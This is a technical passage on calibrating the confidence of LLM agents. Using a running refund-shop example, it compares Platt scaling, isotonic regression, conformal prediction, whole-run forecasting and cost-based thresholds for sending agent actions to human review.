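Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is 50%, the measured share has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Even this estimate takes a lot of computing time. *Beyond the First Error* used eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps in mathematical solutions, which took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or more than 80 seconds per step. Steps that call slow tools would take longer.

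The extra computation may not produce better labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared verifiers trained on labels from continuations, from a language-model judge and from people. The verifier trained on human labels was the best at finding wrong steps, although it had the least data, and the one trained on continuations was the worst despite having the most. A test of finding wrong steps favors labels that measure correctness over labels that measure the chance of recovery, but a shop also needs to know whether a refund amount is correct.

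### Comparing 1,000 refund amounts with the policy

Suppose the shop has recomputed 1,000 refund amounts and grouped them by the agent's stated confidence.

| Average stated confidence | Refunds | Right | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 480 | 0.80 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.090 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010 |

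The ECE is $0.090+0.045+0.010=0.145$. The agent is overconfident in every group, and the largest group contributes the most to the ECE. If the 0.95 confidence were accurate, 30 of that group's 600 refunds would have wrong amounts, but 120 do.

The obvious correction is to replace 0.95 with 0.80, 0.80 with 0.65, and 0.60 with 0.50. The corrected scores have an ECE of zero on these 1,000 refunds, but only because the corrections come from the same refunds, so the shop has to test them on others. Even if the corrected scores were exactly right, random variation would produce an average ECE of about 0.02 on another 1,000 refunds with the same mix of scores.

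The estimate for the smallest group is the least certain. With 50 of 100 refunds right, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 40% and 60%, so the agent's confidence of 0.60 may be only slightly too high. For the largest group, the plausible range is 77% to 83%, which clearly excludes the agent's 0.95.

When a sample contains several steps from each run, all the steps from a run belong in the same set, either fitting or test. Otherwise the correction may do well on the test steps because it was fitted to other steps from the same runs.

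### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Real scores rarely fall into three neat groups, so a correction usually has to cover the whole range from 0 to 1. *Platt scaling* does this with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{corrected confidence}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

where $s$ is the original score and the fit chooses $a$ and $b$ to match the labels as closely as possible. If the score is a probability $c$, it is convenient to use its log-odds, $s=\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. A value of $a$ below 1 then pulls extreme scores toward the middle, and $b$ moves all of them up or down.

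*Isotonic regression* fits a staircase that never falls as the stated confidence increases, without assuming a particular curve. Suppose 60 of 100 refunds were right at a stated confidence of 0.70, but only 55 of 100 at 0.75. Isotonic regression combines the two groups and gives both a corrected value of 0.575.

Applied to the three groups of refunds, the methods give nearly the same results:

| Stated | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling ($a\approx0.52$, $b\approx-0.15$) |
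|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Platt scaling is safer when there are few labels because it estimates only two numbers. Isotonic regression can fit an irregular pattern, but with a small sample it may also fit noise.

A third method, *temperature scaling*, is usually simpler still. For a yes-or-no outcome, it divides the log-odds by a single number, so a score above 0.5 can move toward 0.5 but never cross it. This is a serious limit for an agent that usually fails. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reports tests of several corrections of whole-run confidence on Humanity's Last Exam. Temperature scaling only reduced the ECE of a score based on token probabilities from 0.686 to 0.436, perhaps for this reason. A logistic regression on features of the whole run reached 0.031.

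### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of a corrected probability. The set is just large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This suits the second refund step, where the agent chooses among a customer's orders.

Suppose the shop has 99 past lookups with known answers and, for each, the probabilities that the agent assigned to the customer's orders. It calculates

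$$\text{nonconformity}=1-\text{probability assigned to the right order}$$

for each lookup and sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, the cutoff is the result at position $(99+1)\times0.9=90$. If that result is 0.70, the set for a new customer contains every order with a probability of at least 0.30. An agent that assigns 0.55 to one pair of shoes and 0.40 to another gets a set with both, and should ask the customer. An agent that assigns 0.95 to one order gets a set with only that order. A robot planner called KnowNo, which Lin and colleagues describe, follows the same rule: it acts if the set contains one action and asks for help if it contains several.

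The 90% is an average over all customers. The rate could be higher or lower in cases where the set contains only one order, and that is the rate the shop would most like to know before letting the agent proceed.

The guarantee also requires that the past and new cases be *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of seeing them is the same in any order. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) says this is the method's only assumption. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that the requirement applies to the cases. If the shop estimates the probabilities by sampling the agent several times on one request, dependence among those samples can make the sets larger but doesn't break the guarantee.

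Steps within a run are a harder case, because each action changes what the agent encounters next. Suppose the 99 past lookups all followed a correct reading of the request. If a new prompt makes the agent misread more requests, the right order will more often have a low probability and fall outside the set. The calculation still gives 90%, even though the new cases no longer resemble the 99 it was based on. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other reasons exchangeability is hard to justify in a deployed system, such as model updates and users who adapt to earlier responses.

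Statisticians have developed versions of conformal prediction that tolerate limited changes or adjust the cutoff as new results arrive. Lin and colleagues still consider guarantees for whole agent runs an open problem, and note that applying the standard method separately at each step doesn't provide one. For the shop, conformal prediction is easiest to justify near the start of a run, when requests from different customers are still fairly comparable.

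### What a correction cannot repair

Correcting the confidence scores for the 1,000 refunds changes their values but not their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.62. The Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.19, assuming every refund has its group's average confidence. Giving every refund the overall success rate of 72.5% as its confidence would produce a Brier score of 0.20, so the agent's original scores were worse than this constant and the corrected ones are only slightly better.

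Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in run forecasts. They first tested 300 runs by Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, but the AUROC stayed at 0.59. The size of the improvement is uncertain. When they repeatedly resampled the runs and refitted the correction, the 95% interval for the corrected error was 0.017 to 0.133. Using a single correction for all steps also left forecasts late in the run much too high.

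The second result is more extreme. On ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, so they were usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of the forecasts, so it gave them all almost the same value, about 11%, which was the average success rate over all the steps.

| Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
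|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| After isotonic regression | below 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |

The corrected forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated but contain no useful information about which runs will fail. Reversing the original forecasts would have given an AUROC of about 0.71. But the shop would then have to trust the agent more when it was less confident, which would be reckless without evidence that the same pattern holds in new runs.

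Better discrimination requires new information. Suppose 100 of the 600 refunds with a stated confidence of 0.95 involved a coupon, and the agent got only 20 of those right, compared with 460 of the other 500. The corrected value of 0.80 is right on average but wrong for both kinds of refund. Separate corrections would give 0.20 for refunds with a coupon and 0.92 for those without. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the rescaling of reviewers' scores used no such extra information.

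Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to whole runs. They calculate 48 features from the token probabilities, such as how confidence changes between steps, and use logistic regression on these features to predict whether a run succeeds. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this method had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.61 for the confidence of the last step.

### High confidence at the first error

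An average can also hide the step that matters most. In the ALFWorld tests, Lin and colleagues asked two models for their confidence in each action and compared it with the planner's labels. Both models were underconfident on average at all 50 step positions. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence was about 11 points too low early in the run and 13 points too low late in the run.

At the first step that set the agent back, average stated confidence was 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B. Since 96% of Llama's steps were correct, its typical confidence must also have been roughly 0.84, so the first error apparently received about the same score as an ordinary step.

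Calibration would probably make this worse. Correcting the average underconfidence has to raise most scores, so an error with a stated confidence of 0.84 might rise to about 0.96. The new number would be accurate on average for steps with that score, but the agent's first mistake would look safer.

### How many labels are enough, and when to start again

A correction can be useful even with few labels. Lin and colleagues repeatedly fitted corrections to different numbers of their HotpotQA runs and tested them on the rest. With 25 labeled runs, the corrected forecasts were better calibrated than the originals in about three quarters of the trials, and with 200 they almost always were. More labels didn't improve the ranking. These forecasts were again for whole runs, so each label was the final outcome of a run. Labeling single steps usually takes more work.

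Scores that improve on the originals may still not be accurate enough for a decision. If the true success rate in a group is 80%, 25 labeled refunds measure it to within about 16 percentage points, and 200 to within about 6. High scores need more evidence to verify. If the shop finds no errors in $n$ refunds, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Verifying that a group is at least 99% right therefore takes about 300 refunds without a mistake. How many refunds are worth labeling depends on how much harm a miscalibrated score would cause.

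A simple correction also tends to work better when there are few labels. Zhang and colleagues compared their logistic regression with neural networks and other flexible models on 100 to 400 labeled runs. The logistic regression had the lowest average error and varied much less from one sample to another.

The labels also have to come from the work the agent will do. Zhang and colleagues fitted a correction on one set of tasks and applied it to another without further training.

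| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | ECE when fitted on the target tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams) | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 |

The first transfer worked because the two kinds of question produce similar patterns of confidence. The second failed badly because its probabilities were inaccurate on the new tasks, although it ranked outcomes about as well as the directly fitted version (AUROC 0.645 and 0.644). Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to different reasoning patterns, but a large difference in success rates could have the same effect.

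A shop that replaces its model may likewise be able to keep its scoring method and refit only the correction. It can check whether a refit is needed by labeling a fresh sample after each change. Suppose that after an update, 82 of 120 refunds with a corrected confidence of 0.80 are right. The shop would expect about 96, give or take 9. A result of 82 is unlikely to be chance, so the shop should refit the correction.

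## From step confidence to the reliability of the whole run

A shop wants to know whether a whole refund will go right, which it can't tell from the confidence of a single step. The usual way to combine the steps is to multiply their probabilities of being right. If each of the six refund steps has a 95% chance of being right, the product is $0.95^6\approx0.74$. For a run of twenty such steps, it is $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$.

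Multiplying the step confidences gives the correct probability that the run succeeds if the run succeeds exactly when every step does, if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another, and if the 95% confidence in each step is accurate. Agents can violate all three conditions. A run can succeed despite a wrong step if the agent corrects its mistake in time. An agent that looks up the wrong order will probably also compute the wrong amount. Steps with a stated confidence of 0.95 may be right only 80% of the time.

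If failures at different steps are related, the share of runs that succeed can be far from the product of the step success rates. If all twenty steps always fail together, 95% of runs succeed. If every run contains exactly one failure, spread evenly over the steps, each step still succeeds 95% of the time but no run succeeds. For the six-step refund, the possible range is 70% to 95%, so the product of 74% is close to the worst case.

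### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated product

Lin and colleagues use a coin example to prove that step confidences alone can't determine how often a run succeeds, even when they are perfectly calibrated. Suppose two steps both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 0.25, but half of the runs succeed. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, 0.5 is still calibrated for each step and the product is still 0.25, but no run succeeds. A formula that uses only the step confidences gives the same answer in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

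For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the missing information is the correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes:

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.9, and the correlation between their successes is $\rho$, the probability that both succeed is $0.81+0.09\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.855. With more than two steps, the success rates and the correlations between all pairs of steps aren't enough to determine the probability that every step succeeds.

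Multiplication becomes exact if each factor is the right conditional probability:

$$\Pr(\text{all }T\text{ steps succeed})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(\text{step }t\text{ succeeds}\mid\text{all earlier steps succeeded}).$$

Suppose the agent finds the right order in 900 of 1,000 runs, correctly computes the amount the customer is owed in 900, and does both in 855. The amount is then right in 95% of the runs with the right order, so the rate at which both steps are right is $0.9\times0.95=0.855$. The overall rate for the amount is lower, at 90%, because it includes the 100 runs with the wrong order, where the amount is right in 45.

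A team can measure these conditional rates by evaluating each step only in runs with no earlier mistake, but fewer runs qualify at each later step. If every conditional rate is 95%, only about 377 of 1,000 labeled runs reach the twentieth step without an error. The agent's stated confidence can't replace these measurements, because the agent may be working from an earlier mistake that it hasn't detected.

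Dependence between steps also matters more as a run gets longer. Suppose a step succeeds 90% of the time overall, and its success has a correlation of 0.1 with the run being error-free up to that point. If 90% of runs are still error-free, the step succeeds in 91% of them, so the correlation hardly matters. If only 13.5% of runs are still error-free, the step succeeds in nearly 98% of them.

### How far off the product is in practice

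Lin and colleagues measured the error on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. Qwen3.5-9B played 134 games about four times each, for 512 runs of at most 50 steps each. A step again counted as right if it didn't make the remaining plan longer.

| | Product of the steps' success rates | Runs with no wrong step so far |
|---|---|---|
| At step 20 | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| At step 50 | 13.9% | 27.4% |

The product was too low because wrong steps tended to occur in the same runs. This happened partly because some games are harder than others. Repeating each game made it possible to measure the clustering that difficulty doesn't explain. The correlation between a step being right and all earlier steps in the run being right was 0.079 across all games and only 0.035 within the same game. But when a step counted as right only if it brought the agent closer to the goal, the correlation within games was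 0.395.

The percentages in the table are not task completion rates. The published figures imply that in about 68 of the 249 failed runs, the agent took no wrong step but still didn't finish the task. Multiplying step success rates can't predict such failures.

These calculations multiply measured success rates, but a team running an agent usually has only the agent's stated confidence to multiply. In another test, Qwen2.5-32B answered 150 chains of four school math problems, with each chain in a single conversation. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right.

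| | Chance that all four answers are right |
|---|---|
| Product of the stated confidences | 84.0% |
| Product of the measured success rates | 37.2% |
| Chains that succeeded | 42.0% |

Multiplying the stated confidences gave an estimate for the whole chain that was 42 points too high. Overconfidence in the single answers added 46.8 points to the error, and dependence between answers offset 4.8 of them. Multiplying also made calibration much worse. Across four versions of the test, the calibration error was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains.

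A logistic regression predicted each chain's success from its length and the mean, minimum, maximum and product of its confidences. This reduced the error for whole chains to between 0.04 and 0.18 without modeling dependence between the answers. A team that wants the product of its step confidences to be more accurate should therefore probably correct those confidences before it tries to model dependence.

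The test may understate how much dependence between steps matters. The four problems were unrelated, so a wrong answer could affect the next one only through the shared conversation. In a refund, by contrast, the amount depends directly on the order the agent found. Stated confidence can also be too low, as on ALFWorld, where Qwen3.5-9B understated its confidence in its actions by 22 to 31 points. Errors like that would push the product of the step confidences down further.

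### Run forecasts become too optimistic late in the run

We can ask the agent at each step how likely the whole run is to succeed, instead of combining step scores. Qwen2.5-32B gave such forecasts while answering 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Average forecast | Share that succeeded | Forecast minus success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 points |
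| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 |

The agent's forecasts fell after the third step, but its success rate fell faster. Most questions took three steps, and the agent answered 77% of those correctly. Longer runs had usually hit problems, and the agent apparently didn't lower its forecasts enough to account for the extra steps.

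Lin and colleagues found the same drift in all four of their configurations. "Early" and "late" in the table below mean the first and last ten steps of the ALFWorld runs and the corresponding parts of the much shorter HotpotQA runs.

| Model and task | Early forecast minus success | Late forecast minus success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 points | +28.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 |
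| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 |

The Gemini 3.1 Pro runs repeated the same 300 questions to test whether a stronger model would forecast better. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen (71.7% against 65.7%), but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125), and its forecasts were too high at every step. Gemini's figure for late steps is based on only 13 forecasts, so its size is very uncertain. All the long runs used small open-weight models, so there is no direct evidence here about a frontier model at its fortieth step.

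A single calibration error for the whole run hides the drift. Only 99 of Qwen's 954 HotpotQA forecasts came from the fourth step or later, so the early steps dominate the average. Early forecasts that are too low can also cancel late ones that are too high. For the same reasons, using one correction for all steps, as in the previous section, left the late forecasts too high.

Reporting each step's average forecast minus its success rate, along with the number of runs, is more informative than reporting the worst step's calibration error, because small groups produce large errors by chance. In a simulation with the same number of runs at each step, a perfectly calibrated forecaster typically had a worst-step error 2.2 times its overall error. The agent's ratio was 2.3, so the ratio alone was no reason for concern.

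An agent's confidence in its steps and its forecast for the whole run can also be wrong in opposite directions. In the last ten steps on ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 42 points too high while its confidence in individual actions was 31 points too low, so a correction fitted to one would make the other worse.

### Forecasting from the step number alone

If longer runs are more likely to fail, the step number alone can help predict whether a run will fail. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on the step number alone and compared its predictions with the agent's own estimates. The table gives the AUROC for each, which measures how well it ranked successful runs above failed ones.

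| Source of the forecast | Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated forecast | 0.591 | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| Product of step confidences so far | 0.630 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Step number alone | 0.562 | 0.755 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the number of steps predicted success much better than asking the agent did. The easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. The product of the step confidences also predicted success fairly well, perhaps because it falls with every step and so partly measures the run's length.

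The results were different on HotpotQA. With Qwen2.5-32B, the agent's stated forecast ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was too small to be reliable. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, most runs were so short that the step number ranked them no better than chance (0.495), and the agent's forecast was clearly better. Gemini's forecast was still much worse calibrated than the forecast based on the step number.

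A fair baseline can use only information available when the prediction is made. On HotpotQA, adding the run's total length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but that length is unknown until the run ends. Most runs that hit the length limit failed, so total length partly reveals the outcome.

A forecast should at least beat one based on the step number alone, but the step number isn't a good monitor. It gives every run that reaches a given step the same probability, so it can't help a shop choose among a hundred refunds that are all about to be paid. In a fixed workflow, it may provide almost no information. The number of tool calls could be more useful, since a refund agent on its fifteenth call has probably run into trouble. If a more complex forecast can't beat such a count, the shop has no reason to pay for it.

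### What happens after the first error

ALFWorld's planner shows when each run first went wrong and whether the agent recovered.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one wrong step | 201 of 512 | 258 of 416 |
| Average position of the first wrong step | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Agent later made up the lost ground | 60% | 63% |
| Run still succeeded | 10.0% | 7.8% |
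| Run succeeded after an early first error | 2.9% | 5.6% |

The agents usually got back to where they had been before the mistake, but few then finished the task. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage, which left too few to finish within the 50-step limit. By comparison, the published figures imply that about 78% of Qwen's runs and about 71% of Llama's succeeded when they contained no wrong step.

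This difference overstates how much harm the first error does. Hard games cause both more wrong steps and more failures, and successful runs end sooner, which leaves less time for mistakes. Still, a warning that comes only when the run is visibly failing will usually be too late. A refund leaves even less room for recovery, because if the agent retrieves the wrong order at the second step, it sends the money three steps later.

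### Weighting the steps instead of multiplying them

A product treats every step alike, but an uncertain order lookup probably matters more than an uncertain greeting. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, gave each step a weight and combined the weighted uncertainties as a root mean square:

$$U_{\text{run}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}.$$

Here $U_i$ is the uncertainty of step $i$, calculated from its token probabilities, and $W_i$ is its weight. Squaring gives the largest values more influence. Suppose five refund steps each have an uncertainty of 0.1 and the order lookup has 0.8. The ordinary average is 0.22, but the root mean square is 0.34. If the lookup has a weight of 2 and the other steps a weight of 1, the result rises to 0.66. The root mean square is a score for ranking runs, and it needs calibration before anyone can read it as a probability of failure.

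The weights come from two measurements at each step: how far the run has drifted from the original question, and how poorly the tool's response fits what the agent was trying to do. The simplest version adds the two. The main version uses a hidden Markov model, which infers from the sequence of measurements whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track. People have to label example steps to train the model.

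The tests used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o on HotpotQA, on the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, and on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated steps of reasoning. These AUROCs are averages over the three models, calculated from the published results:

| | HotpotQA | MMLU | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from a single step | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| All steps, equal weights | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
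| All steps, learned weights | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Using all the steps helped a little, and the learned weights made a large difference only on StrategyQA, which had 229 test questions. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, a plain geometric mean of the steps (0.785) did slightly better than the learned weights (0.778).

The gains did not carry over to customer service. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested similar weighting on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of tau2-bench, with five models from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3. Over the 15 combinations of model and domain, the best weighted version averaged an AUROC of 0.434, worse than chance. The version with equal weights scored 0.426, and the probability of the agent's last action alone scored 0.53. Weights from a hidden Markov model beat equal weights in 7 of the 15 combinations, about as many as expected by chance.

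Bouchard and Chauhan stress that they did not reproduce SAUP exactly. Their records contained the agent's actions but not its separate reasoning, and nobody had labeled whether each step was on track, so their result doesn't refute the original method. *Proxy Confidence* reported that most failures on tau2-bench are omissions, which step scores can't reveal. This may explain the poor results.

Simpler ways of combining token probabilities were also unreliable. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the probability of each action over the run gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first action gave 0.23. For GPT-4o-mini, scoring each run by its least certain action gave 0.72 on retail tasks but a misleading 0.24 on telecom tasks. Some of this variation is noise, since GPT-4o-mini completed only 12 telecom tasks. But a team that picks a rule because it worked elsewhere could trust the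 wrong runs.

### Scoring the run as a whole

Bouchard and Chauhan also tested methods that don't combine step scores. They asked the model to judge the transcript of its own run, or ran each task three more times and measured how well the runs agreed. The table covers the three tau2-bench domains and BFCL-v4, another test of tool use over several turns. For each combination of model and task set, it counts only the best variant of each method.

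| Method | Extra agent runs | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Combine token probabilities | 0 | 0.63 |
| Ask the model to judge its run | 0 | 0.69 |
| Compare the final messages | 3 | 0.60 |
| Compare the actions taken | 3 | 0.71 |
| Have another model compare the outcomes | 3 | 0.69 |

Choosing the best variant after seeing the results inflates these scores beyond what a team could expect in practice. This should help token probabilities most, because that method had the most variants, but it still scored lower than asking the model to judge its own run. Self-judgment is also the cheapest of the better methods, since it takes only one extra call. It is not dependable everywhere, though. On airline tasks, one form of it scored 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3.

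Agreement between runs is misleading when an agent keeps making the same mistake. Qwen2.5-7B failed 31 of the 50 airline tasks in all four runs. Its actions agreed across runs about as much on those tasks (0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1) as on tasks it sometimes solved (0.46).

With labeled runs, a team can learn which patterns precede failure instead of choosing a rule in advance. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* does this with Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), the 48-feature logistic regression from the previous section. The features measure how token probabilities change from step to step, how steady they are within a step, their values at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. Zhang and colleagues found that the strongest single predictor was most often a feature of the first or last step, but that no group of features was enough by itself.

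The table compares HTC with two simpler scores after temperature scaling. Each cell gives the calibration error, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | Last step's token probabilities | Average over the whole run | HTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.071 (0.698) | 0.077 (0.691) | 0.068 (0.752) |
| GPQA | 0.139 (0.610) | 0.136 (0.643) | 0.102 (0.706) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.436 (0.628) | 0.433 (0.570) | 0.031 (0.644) |

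Averaging confidence over the whole run was no better overall than using the last step's confidence. HTC's advantage must then come from its more detailed features and from fitting them to known outcomes, not just from including every step. On Humanity's Last Exam, nearly all of the improvement was in calibration, and HTC ranked the runs only slightly better than last-step confidence did.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven sets of tasks and applied it to an eighth, GAIA, which tests planning and tool use. Its calibration error there was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 of a version trained on GAIA itself. But its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from giving every run a 50% chance of success. The general version was well calibrated but added very little information about which runs would succeed. The version trained on GAIA did somewhat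 better, with a Brier score of 0.233 and an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.647 for the general version.

HTC needs token probabilities, and it normally scores a run only after it has ended, which is soon enough to choose which refunds to review but too late to stop a payment. A team could fit the same kind of model to the steps before the payment in past runs, using the outcomes of those runs as labels. A few features might be enough, such as the lowest step confidence, the number of tool calls and whether any call failed. Lin and colleagues left both SAUP and HTC out of their experiments, so their results don't show whether either can predict better than the step number. A team that fits its own forecast can compare it with the step number on runs that it kept out of the fitting.

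## Deciding what to stop and what to send to a person

A low confidence score has no effect until someone decides what should happen next. If an agent is about to issue a refund, for example, the harness could block it, send it to a person for review, ask the customer, or let it through with a flag. The right choice depends on why the score is low, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone can still prevent it.

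### Matching the response to the source of doubt

| Response | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with a flag | A mistake is cheap, or a later step will catch it | The agent is unsure of the return reason, which doesn't affect the amount |
| Retry | The fault is probably temporary, and repeating the step is harmless | The order search timed out |
| Gather evidence | The answer is in a record the agent hasn't read | The agent hasn't checked for a coupon |
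| Ask the user | Only the user knows the answer | The customer bought two similar pairs of shoes |
| Abstain | No available action would meet the request | The customer wants a payment method that the shop's tools don't support |
| Hand over to a person | Somebody else has better judgment, or the authority | The policy doesn't cover this case |

Gathering evidence and asking the user resolve different kinds of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues point out that more searching can't reveal what a user meant, and users may not know the facts that an agent lacks. In the method they describe, the agent asks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty that matters for the decision, and only if the answer is worth the interruption. The refund agent may be most uncertain about why the customer is returning the shoes. But if the policy gives the same refund for any reason, the agent should ask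 which pair the customer is returning instead.

Asking the agent to try again works best when something has visibly gone wrong. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) compared interventions on nine benchmarks with four models and found that feedback mainly repaired failures that left a visible signal. A rejected payment call leaves such a signal, but a $60 refund that should have been $54 doesn't.

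### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $50 on average, including the complaint and the correction, and a review costs $4. If the agent's confidence $c$ is accurate, paying without a review costs $(1-c)\times\$50$ on average. With a loss $L$ and a review cost $C$, a review is worthwhile when

$$(1-c)L>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c<1-\frac{C}{L}=1-\frac{4}{50}=0.92.$$

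Lin and colleagues trace this rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The threshold depends only on the costs, so it should vary with how much a mistaken refund would cost. The shop should review a refund with confidence below 0.992 if a mistake would cost $500, but only below 0.20 if it would cost $5.

We can apply the 0.92 threshold to the 1,000 refund amounts used earlier to illustrate calibration, assuming for now that reviewers catch every error.

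| Policy | Refunds reviewed | Wrong refunds paid | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 275 | $13,750 | $0 | $13,750 |
| Threshold on the raw scores | 400 | 120 | $6,000 | $1,600 | $7,600 |
| Threshold on the corrected scores | 1,000 | 0 | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

With the raw scores, 600 refunds skip review because the agent gives them a confidence of 0.95, although only 80% are right. Correcting the scores saves $3,600 by sending every refund to review, which the shop could have done without a score. Calibration also shows that the score separates right from wrong refunds too poorly to reduce the review work.

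More information about each refund could change this. Of the 600 refunds in the top group, the 500 without a coupon were right 92% of the time, which is the break-even point. Paying them without review would cost $2,000 in errors, the same amount as reviewing them all.

### When reviewers miss errors or cause them

If reviewers catch only a share $k$ of the errors, a review prevents less loss and the threshold falls to

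$$c<1-\frac{C}{kL}.$$

With $k=0.7$, the threshold is $1-4/35\approx0.89$. Reviewing all 1,000 refunds costs $8,125, because reviewers miss about 82 of the 275 errors. Releasing the 500 refunds without a coupon would now save $600, since their 92% success rate is above the threshold.

Reviewers can also turn a correct refund into a wrong one, and automatic interventions can derail a run that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a simple test for this. Let $p$ be the share of runs that would fail without help, $r$ the share of those that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of good runs that it ruins. The intervention helps only if

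$$pr>(1-p)d,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

An intervention that rescues 40% of failing runs and ruins 10% of good ones is therefore worthwhile only if more than 20% of runs would otherwise fail. If an agent fails 15% of the time, the intervention would do more harm than good, however accurately a monitor predicts failure overall. The paper recommends measuring all three rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention. For a reliable agent, a pilot of that size gives only a rough estimate, because if 10 of 100 runs fail, the rescue rate is estimated from just those 10.

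*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) shows that constant intervention can hurt an agent's performance. When its controller could intervene throughout a run, it did so 93% of the time and lowered the agent's overall score by 0.07. With a rule that limited when it could intervene, the rate fell to 23% and the score was 0.03 higher than the unmodified agent's. Across nine decision rules, those that intervened more often tended to perform worse, although frequency may not be the only cause.

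### Why the risk of failure is not enough

A review is more useful before an action that is hard to undo. An agent can close a file it opened by mistake, but it may be unable to recover a payment sent to the wrong person. The threshold rule ignores this difference and treats a review as equally useful at any point in the run.

Two runs can be equally likely to fail when only one is worth sending to a person. Suppose two refund runs each have an 80% chance of failing and a failure costs $50, so continuing without a review costs $40 on average. In the first run, the agent has probably chosen the wrong order but hasn't paid yet. A $4 review cuts the chance of failure to 10%, which brings the expected cost down to $9, including the review, and saves $31. In the second run, the agent has probably already paid the wrong person and nobody can recover the money, so a review would add $4 to the cost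 without preventing the loss.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, call this difference the *intervention advantage*. To calculate it at a given moment, subtract the expected value of letting the agent carry on from the expected value of stepping in, with all costs included:

$$\text{intervention advantage}=V_{\text{step in}}-V_{\text{carry on}}.$$ Correcting a failure score can't recover this information, because runs with the same score still have the same score afterwards.

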